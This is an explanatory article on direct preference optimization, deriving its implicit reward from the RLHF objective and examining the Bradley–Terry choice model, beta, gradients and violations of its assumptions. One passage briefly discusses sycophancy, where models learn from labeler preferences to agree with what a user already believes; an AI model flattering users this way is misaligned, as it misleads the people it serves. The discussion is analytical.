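# Direct preference optimization: the implicit reward model and the Bradley–Terry choice model in its loss

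## Learning from comparisons, and three things a model of the human can mean

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons. Each comparison is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking which one somebody preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. RLHF uses the comparisons to train an extra network, called a reward model, that can score any response. It then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

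When most people talk about an AI system's "model of human preferences", they mean the reward model. DPO has no such component, but its loss (the quantity that training minimizes) still contains the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule for how hidden scores turn into choices. Understanding what DPO removes and what it keeps requires knowing what was in the reward model, starting with the data.

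### Preference data

A record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A describes sunlight bouncing around in the air, while response B names Rayleigh scattering and explains how it depends on wavelength. If a labeler picks A, the record contains the prompt, A as chosen and B as rejected, but not why the labeler preferred A or how strongly.

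Labelers often report how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Anthropic's early interface offered an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but the developers reduced each rating to a single bit for training, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF. "Chosen" means only that the labeler preferred that response to the other one. If both answers to a maths problem are wrong, a labeler can still pick the less wrong one, and a model can still learn something from the pair. Developers accept so little information per comparison because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because telling a better answer from a worse one is much easier than writing a good one.

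The best-documented example of this kind of labeling comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's precursor to ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 screened contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Because two screened people with the same written instructions disagreed more than a quarter of the time about which response was better, any formula fitted to data like this has to use probabilities.

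Many current labels don't come from people. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that in most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods, a frontier model rates the outputs of other models to pick the winner. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the chosen responses from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B), so the label records which model wrote the response. The loss function is the same whether a person or a model supplied the label, so the "model of the human" is sometimes not a model of human choices.

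### RLHF in three stages

RLHF uses preference data in the second of three stages. InstructGPT established this three-stage process, and Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, presents it as the canonical recipe.

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained language model has only learned to continue text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers train it further on good answers written by people until it reliably answers (InstructGPT's dataset had about 13,000 prompts). This fine-tuned model also becomes the *reference model*, which is kept fixed and used to measure how much later training changes the model.

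The developers then build an *explicit reward model*, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. They copy the fine-tuned model and replace its final layer, which produces word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter language model, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

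The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model now goes by the name *policy*, the field's word for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The actions here are whole responses to a prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. No labeler takes part at this point; InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for the stage came with no human labels. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, training looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that achieves

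$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r_\phi$ the reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. The coefficient *beta* scales the penalty. If a response is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the log ratio is about 2.3, and with beta at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points of reward.

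The reward model was trained only on responses like those the fine-tuned model writes. Without the penalty, the policy could move far from such responses and produce poor text that still scores highly. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF has since become one part of a longer training process that also includes more elaborate fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

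### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model has to get from a pile of binary labels to a numerical score, and it needs some assumption about how the two connect. The usual one is that each response $i$ has a hidden strength $\pi_i > 0$ (in this formula $\pi$ is a number attached to an item, not a policy), and that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

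Scores are easier to work with than strengths. If the score is $r_i = \log \pi_i$, the formula becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being the labeler's choice, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Put another way, the gap in scores is the *log-odds* of the choice: the logarithm of the probability of picking $i$ divided by the probability of picking $j$.

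*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to work on chess that Ernst Zermelo published in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it is named after them. The Elo ratings that chess players still use are closely related to it. The paper collects more than twenty separate derivations, and two of them show what kind of assumption the formula is.

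One way to derive the Bradley–Terry model starts from odds. Suppose judges prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by three to one. If odds always multiply along such a chain, judges must prefer A to C by six to one. If this rule holds for every triple of items, the Bradley–Terry model follows, because taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and each log-odds can then be written as a difference of two scores.

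The other derivation is from Luce's Choice Axiom of 1959, which comes from mathematical psychology. Suppose a person choosing from a menu of A, B and C picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Under the axiom, removing C leaves the ratio between A and B at two to one, so the person now picks A two thirds of the time. The probabilities on the full menu therefore serve as strengths for every smaller menu, and for a menu of two they give exactly the formula above.

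Bradley–Terry can also be explained in terms of noise, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each time the judge looks at an item, a random amount is added to the item's true score, and the judge picks the item with the larger total. If the random amounts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices follow Bradley–Terry. If they follow the normal distribution instead, the result is the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model, which usually fits data about equally well.

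RLHF changed one thing about how the model works. In a chess league every player has a single number and plays many games, so a statistician can estimate each number separately. A response from a language model turns up in a few comparisons at most, all with other responses to the same prompt, and a separate number for it would be no help with the next response. So RLHF replaces the list of numbers with a function, $r_\phi(x,y)$, which a network computes from the text. The same network can then score prompts and responses that no labeler ever saw. Training it means minimizing, over all the pairs in the data,

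$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the network already scores the chosen response 1 point higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

This expression depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. The amount added can even differ from prompt to prompt, because labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the answers their labelers had written had an average score of zero.

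### Three senses of "a model of the human"

With the pieces of RLHF laid out, the phrase "a model of the human" turns out to cover three different things.

A model of the human can mean a *choice rule*, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce the labels in the data. Bradley–Terry is a choice rule. It has no term for who is choosing, so it applies equally to a labeler who likes short answers and to one who likes long ones. In RLHF, the choice rule is the $\sigma$ in the reward model's loss. It has no trainable parameters, so the data can't change it. The reinforcement learning stage doesn't apply the rule, since PPO works with the raw scores, but those scores are still in units of log-odds. A one-point difference in reward between two responses corresponds to log-odds of 1 that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring one. Beta sets how much reward is needed to offset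 a given distance from the reference model.

A model of the human can also mean the *preference content*, i.e. what the labelers prefer. For example, they pick the explanation with the bouncing sunlight over the one with Rayleigh scattering, at least when the reader is six. RLHF stores this content in the weights of the reward network, and anyone with a copy can query it by scoring responses. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. To check how well the preferences generalized, they split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but the same team had hired and instructed all five groups.

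The choice rule needs to be kept apart from the content because labels, which are all anyone sees, can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into behaviour, biases included. They prove that any reward function can produce any behaviour, given some planner. One of their constructions flips the signs of both the reward function and the planner. Suppose labelers pick A over B 73 times in 100. Bradley–Terry implies that A scores 1 point higher than B, while a reversed rule, under which people tend to pick what they like less, implies that B scores 1 point higher. Both accounts predict the same labels, so collecting more won't distinguish them.

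One might hope to rule out the perverse account as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, because a program for the flipped pair is about as short as a program for the sensible one. Their formal setting is an agent acting in an environment, not a labeler comparing texts, but the sign flip goes through in either case. Someone has to supply the choice rule from outside the data, and in RLHF an engineer does it by typing a log-sigmoid into the loss. (Labels can still contradict a particular choice rule. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of Bradley–Terry scores will reproduce that.)

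The remaining sense is an *internal representation of people*, meaning something inside a network that tracks what a person believes, wants or is likely to do, and that the network uses to make predictions. A network that predicts human text would plausibly do better with one. To continue an argument on a forum, for example, it helps to keep track of who is angry and who has misread the question. Rafailov and colleagues assume something like this in their introduction, where they want a language model to be "aware" of a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it half the time, but they don't measure any such awareness.

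A representation of people is different from preference content, even when the two work together. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user already believes, illustrates the difference. Lambert lists it among the biases that can pass from labelers into preference data and then into the trained model. That labelers reward agreement is a fact about preference content. To do the same, a reward network would need some estimate of what this particular user believes, and that estimate would be a representation of a person. In RLHF, such a representation could be in the reward network, which is initialized as a copy of a language model. It could equally be in the policy, the reference model, or any other network trained on large amounts of human writing. Experiments are needed to find out whether any of these networks contains one.

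DPO belongs to a family of *direct methods*, which train the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. These methods are widely used, and Lambert's list of models trained with DPO or a variant includes Zephyr-β from October 2023, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B. The training data can be the same as in RLHF. But without a reward network whose scores can be inspected, someone who wants to know how training modeled the labelers' preferences has only the policy, the reference model it started from, and the loss that connected them. The choice rule, the preference content and any representation of people have to be found among those three.

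## How DPO writes the reward in terms of the policy

RLHF fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that does best under it. In theory, an exact formula gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward, so a policy and its reference model are enough to work out which reward the policy is optimal for. DPO substitutes the result for the reward network's score in the reward model's loss. The derivation uses only logarithms and one standard inequality.

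### The best policy for a given reward

The reinforcement learning stage maximizes the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit inside a single average. For any reward function $r(x,y)$, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

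Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum and doesn't change which policy is best. And since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms merge into one:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right].$$

The denominator contains the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If these products added up to 1, the inner average would be the KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy would be the denominator itself.

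Usually the numbers don't add up to 1, so the next step is to divide them by their total,

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which goes by the name of the partition function. It depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on the policy. Dividing by it therefore only adds a constant to the objective, and the policy that minimizes the objective is

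$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and beta is 1. Multiplying each probability by $e^{r}$ gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to 2.793. Dividing by this total gives the optimal policy, which has probabilities of about 0.179 for A, 0.292 for B and 0.529 for C, so C, the response with the highest reward, goes from least likely to most likely.

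$Z(x)$ is easy to compute when there are only three possible responses. But a language model chooses each token (a word fragment that it reads or writes) from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, so there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all of them. Because this sum is too large to compute, developers who had a reward model and knew this formula still used reinforcement learning to approach $\pi^*$.

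*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) lists two of the formula's conditions: the reference model and the policies under consideration must give positive probability to the same responses, and $Z(x)$ must be finite. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the formula does too, whatever the reward, because it multiplies by the reference model's probability. The minimum is also over all probability distributions, including ones that no actual network could produce.

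### From the policy back to the reward

Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right requires only the probabilities that two language models give to one response. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ that is still in training, the same expression defines the *implicit reward*:

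$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The implicit reward is positive if the response is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, negative if it is less probable, and zero if the two probabilities are equal.

In the example, the implicit reward of A is $\log(0.179/0.5)$, or about −1.03. For B it is about −0.03 and for C about 0.97. The true rewards were 0, 1 and 2, so the implicit rewards have the same gaps of 1, but each is too low by about 1.03, which is $\log Z$.

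B's probability fell slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292, even though B has a higher reward than A and labelers would choose it over A 73% of the time. C's probability rose so much that both A's and B's had to fall. So a response can win a comparison and still have a negative implicit reward.

The remaining obstacle is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is no easier to compute than before. It disappears when the reward goes into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards include the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

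$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right).$$

The true rewards of C and A differ by 2, and so do their implicit rewards. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives an 88% chance that the labeler picks C over A, whichever rewards are used.

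$Z(x)$ cancels in any choice model that uses only the difference between the two scores. Thurstone's model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one, is another example. $Z(x)$ would not cancel if labelers' choices also depended on the level of the scores, for example if they chose at random whenever both answers were terrible. *DPO Unchained* (2025) goes further and argues that methods of this kind can be justified without any specific model of human choice.

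Rafailov and colleagues also extend the derivation to full rankings using the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as if the labeler picked the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. All the candidates share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels at every step. With two candidates, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

### The loss

The last step is to replace the unknown optimal policy with the one in training and to look for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. This gives the DPO loss:

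$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\Big( \beta \Big[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \Big] \Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset, $N$ the number of pairs in it, $x$ a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training changes only the weights $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays fixed, and the developer sets $\beta$ in advance. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two implicit rewards into the probability of the labeler's choice, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

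The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). To compute the loss on one pair, developers run both the policy and the reference model over both responses and sum each response's token log-probabilities. The policy doesn't have to generate any text during training. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities once, before training, which according to Lambert halves peak memory use.

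The loss looks much like the one for the explicit reward model. For a single pair, the two are

$$\text{reward model:}\quad -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The DPO loss uses the same logistic function as the reward model's loss and can use the same data. Only the score differs, since $r_\phi$ comes from a network built to output a number, while $\hat r_\theta$ comes from the probabilities of two language models. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the DPO loss as the Bradley–Terry loss with the scaled log-ratio plugged in.

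DPO keeps the choice rule in the loss and moves the preference content out of the reward network. Rafailov and colleagues write that "the policy network represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward," but calculating the reward also requires the reference model. For example, if the trained policy gives C a probability of 0.529, a reader can't tell whether training raised or lowered it without knowing that it started at 0.2.

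Training usually begins with the policy as an exact copy of the reference model. Every implicit reward is then zero, so each response in a pair has a predicted probability of 1/2 of being preferred, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

In the original DPO procedure, the reference model generates both responses in each pair before people label them. In a public dataset, another model may have generated the responses. If developers don't have that model, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference, so that the responses in the data aren't too unlikely under it.

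### Which rewards a policy can express

A reward network can output any number for any response. A policy's probabilities have to add up to 1, so it might seem that the implicit reward can express fewer preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it can't express fewer, provided the policy can be any distribution. Their proof starts by sorting reward functions into classes. Two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ are equivalent if

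$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

for some function $f$ of the prompt alone. In the three-response example, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (5, 6, 7) and (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97) all belong to one class.

Lemma 1 states that equivalent rewards give the same choice probabilities under Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce, because the term by which they differ depends only on the prompt and cancels, as $Z(x)$ did. Therefore, no number of comparisons can identify a single reward within an equivalence class.

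Lemma 2 states that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the weight of every response and the total $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the two factors cancel. The labels determine the reward only up to $f(x)$, which doesn't affect the optimal policy.

Theorem 1 says that if the reference model gives every response a positive probability and beta is positive, every class contains a reward of the form

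$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for some policy $\pi$. The proof is short. Take any reward in the class and subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from it. That term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and by the formula for the reward in terms of the policy, the result is exactly the log-ratio above, with the optimal policy for that reward as $\pi$.

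Each class contains only one such reward. If two policies gave rewards in the same class, their probabilities would differ by a factor that depends only on the prompt. For each prompt, both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so this factor has to be 1 and the policies are the same.

Out of all the equivalent rewards, then, DPO selects the one for which

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1.$$

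This fixes the reward's zero point, which InstructGPT's developers had to set by hand. In DPO, a response has zero reward when it is as probable as it was before training, regardless of how good it is. Implicit rewards for different prompts are not comparable, because the subtracted term $\beta \log Z(x)$ varies from prompt to prompt. If an answer to a cooking question scores 2 and an answer to a tax question scores 1, it doesn't follow that people like the cooking answer more.

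The reward's zero point does not affect which policy is optimal, but Rafailov and colleagues argue that it affects PPO in practice. Without the normalizing term, PPO's gradient estimates can be very noisy, and learning can become unstable. Developers deal with this by training an extra network to estimate the term or by subtracting the score of a human-written answer, but DPO requires neither step.

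Theorem 1 depends heavily on the words "for some policy", which allow $\pi$ to be any distribution, as if the model were a table with a separate entry for each response to each prompt. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that real language models have far fewer parameters than such a table would have entries. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies when the reward network can represent the true reward, the policy network can represent the optimal policy, and the data are unlimited. Without these assumptions, either method can produce the better policy.

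### The gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If $u$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, the loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model's probabilities are constants and drop out, which leaves

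$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big].$$

(An appendix to the original paper swaps the chosen and rejected responses in its derivation of this formula. The version in the main text is correct.)

The bracket on the right raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor in front of it, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, scales this update. It is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. At the start of training it is 0.5 for every pair. It falls to about 0.05 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, so the pair has little further influence, and it is about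 0.95 when the chosen response's reward is 3 lower.

Rafailov and colleagues consider this weight important because of their results with unlikelihood, a simpler loss that raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without such weighting. The model trained with this loss wrote summaries of Reddit posts that consisted mostly of the word "when" repeated. They attribute this to the loss lowering the probability of rejected responses without limit.

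Even with the weight in place, pushing the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down doesn't guarantee that they move that way. The same network computes both, so a change that lowers one can lower the other, and the loss depends only on the gap between them. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 3, the gap widens by 2, just as it would if the chosen one's rose by 1 and the rejected one's fell by 1.

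In real training runs, the chosen and rejected responses can both become less probable while the model gets better at separating them. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this for Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, describes a run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the chosen response's probability drifts down as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) finds that the decline rarely reverses. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three passes.

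A chosen response can lose probability even when nothing has gone wrong. In the three-response example, B lost a little at the exact optimum, and that probability went to C, which had a higher reward. But in a real run, the probability can go to responses that no labeler compared with anything, and the loss on a pair has no term that controls where it goes.

The 2023 experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On a movie-review task, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO got more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO wasn't adopted more widely until that autumn, when, according to Lambert, other groups worked out which data and settings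 it needed, including surprisingly low learning rates.

### What beta does

Beta entered the derivation as the price of moving away from the reference model. Its effect on the optimal policy is easiest to see by comparing two responses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, rearrange the formula for $\pi^*$ into

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

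On the left is how strongly the optimal policy favors one response over the other. That equals how strongly the reference model favored it, plus the reward gap divided by beta. A small beta lets the reward dominate, while a large one leaves the reference model's habits mostly in place. For the three responses from before, the optimal policies at three values of beta are:

| Response | Reward | Reference | Beta = 0.25 | Beta = 1 | Beta = 4 |
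|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.179 | 0.412 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.027 | 0.292 | 0.317 |
| C | 2 | 0.200 | 0.972 | 0.529 | 0.271 |

With beta at 4, the optimal policy still produces A most often and C least often, the reverse of their reward order. Yang and colleagues consider cases like this a flaw in the derivation. They argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the optimal policy gives every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and that the original paper assumed this without stating it.

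The algebra doesn't need that assumption. At beta 4 the implicit rewards are −0.78, 0.22 and 1.22. The gaps are still 1, so Bradley–Terry still gives the right choice probabilities. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, RLHF's optimal policy also gives the rejected response a higher probability in these cases. Their result does show that the implicit reward measures how far training has moved a response's probability relative to the reference model, so a policy can rank two responses correctly by implicit reward and still write the worse one more often.

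Beta also determines how large a change in probability corresponds to a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues set it to 0.1 by default in their 2023 experiments and to 0.5 for the Reddit summaries. At 0.5, a reward gap of 1 means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7, since the start of training. At 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. These are probabilities of whole responses, so the change per token can be small. If a 200-token chosen response accounted for the entire change at 0.1, each of its tokens would become only about 5% more probable on average.

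In RLHF, developers can train one reward model and then try several values of beta in the reinforcement learning stage. DPO has only one loss, and beta is part of it. Lambert calls DPO's distance from the reference model "static" because the dataset and beta together determine the solution that minimizes the loss, whereas reinforcement learning keeps updating the policy using scores on new samples. This is true in the ideal case, but if a pair appears once in the data with a single label, widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards always lowers the loss. How far the policy moves from the reference model therefore also depends on when training stops.

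Finally, beta carries an assumption about the labelers. In the form used here, Bradley–Terry says that a gap of 1 produces a 73% preference, but that figure depends on the units of the reward. A more general version of the rule divides the gap by a noise scale $s$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{s}\right).$$

Careful labelers have a small $s$, so even a slight difference in reward decides most of their choices, while for careless ones $s$ is large. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) repeats the derivation with this version, writing $\lambda$ for the coefficient on the KL penalty. The number that ends up in front of the log-ratios in the loss is

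$$\beta = \frac{\lambda}{s}.$$

This is not visible in the standard derivation because it sets $s$ to 1, which amounts to choosing the units of the reward. As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes, multiplying the reward and the KL coefficient by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But once something else fixes the units of the reward, $\lambda$ and $s$ mean different things, and the DPO loss contains only their ratio, beta. A developer who raises beta from 0.1 to 0.2 may intend to double the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but assuming half as much labeler noise would give the same loss and train the same policy.

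## What the Bradley–Terry rule assumes about people

DPO uses the reward model's logistic loss, so it makes the same assumptions as the Bradley–Terry model about the people who labeled the data. Real choices can violate those assumptions, and a short calculation on any three responses to the same prompt shows whether they do.

### What the rule commits DPO to

The Bradley–Terry rule assumes that each response to a prompt has one score, which doesn't depend on the response it is compared with. The probability that a labeler prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores, and the same logistic curve converts that gap into a probability for every pair. Two excellent answers 1 point apart should therefore split labelers in the same proportions as two terrible answers 1 point apart, and the order in which the answers appear shouldn't matter. The rule also uses the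 same scores for everyone who labeled the data, as if one person had made all the choices.

The Bradley–Terry rule can easily fail when two responses are nearly identical. Suppose labelers split evenly between a poem and a short story, and a second version of the poem adds a typo. The version with the typo still wins nearly half of its comparisons with the story, because people who like poems won't switch over one typo. Under Bradley–Terry, both versions of the poem must then have about the same score as the story, so labelers should split almost evenly between the two versions. In reality, hardly anyone would pick the one with the typo.

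The derivation from random noise assumes that the random amounts for the two responses are independent, but that assumption fails here. A labeler who happens to love poems will like both versions more, so comparing them cancels most of the noise and leaves only the typo.

### Testing the rule on three responses

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of each choice is a difference of two scores. Going around any three responses, the differences cancel:

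$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

This sum can be computed from how often labelers choose each response over each other one, without knowing the scores. Some set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the sum is zero for every triangle of responses. In that case, one such set comes from picking any response as a baseline and using each response's log-odds against the baseline as its score.

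Suppose labelers choose A over B, B over C, and A over C, each 70% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, since A is the favorite and C comes last. But a 70% choice has log-odds of 0.85, so the log-odds around the triangle sum to 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85, and Bradley–Terry requires a sum of zero. To meet that requirement, labelers would have to choose A over C 84% of the time.

Replacing the logistic curve with another one doesn't solve the problem. Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve, would require 85%. No rule under which a larger gap always means a higher percentage can fit the example, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps and so has to be larger than either.

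Fairly ordinary behavior could produce these numbers. If 40% of labelers always rank A above B and B above C, and the other 60% are tired and click at random, the higher-ranked option in every pair gets 70% of the choices.

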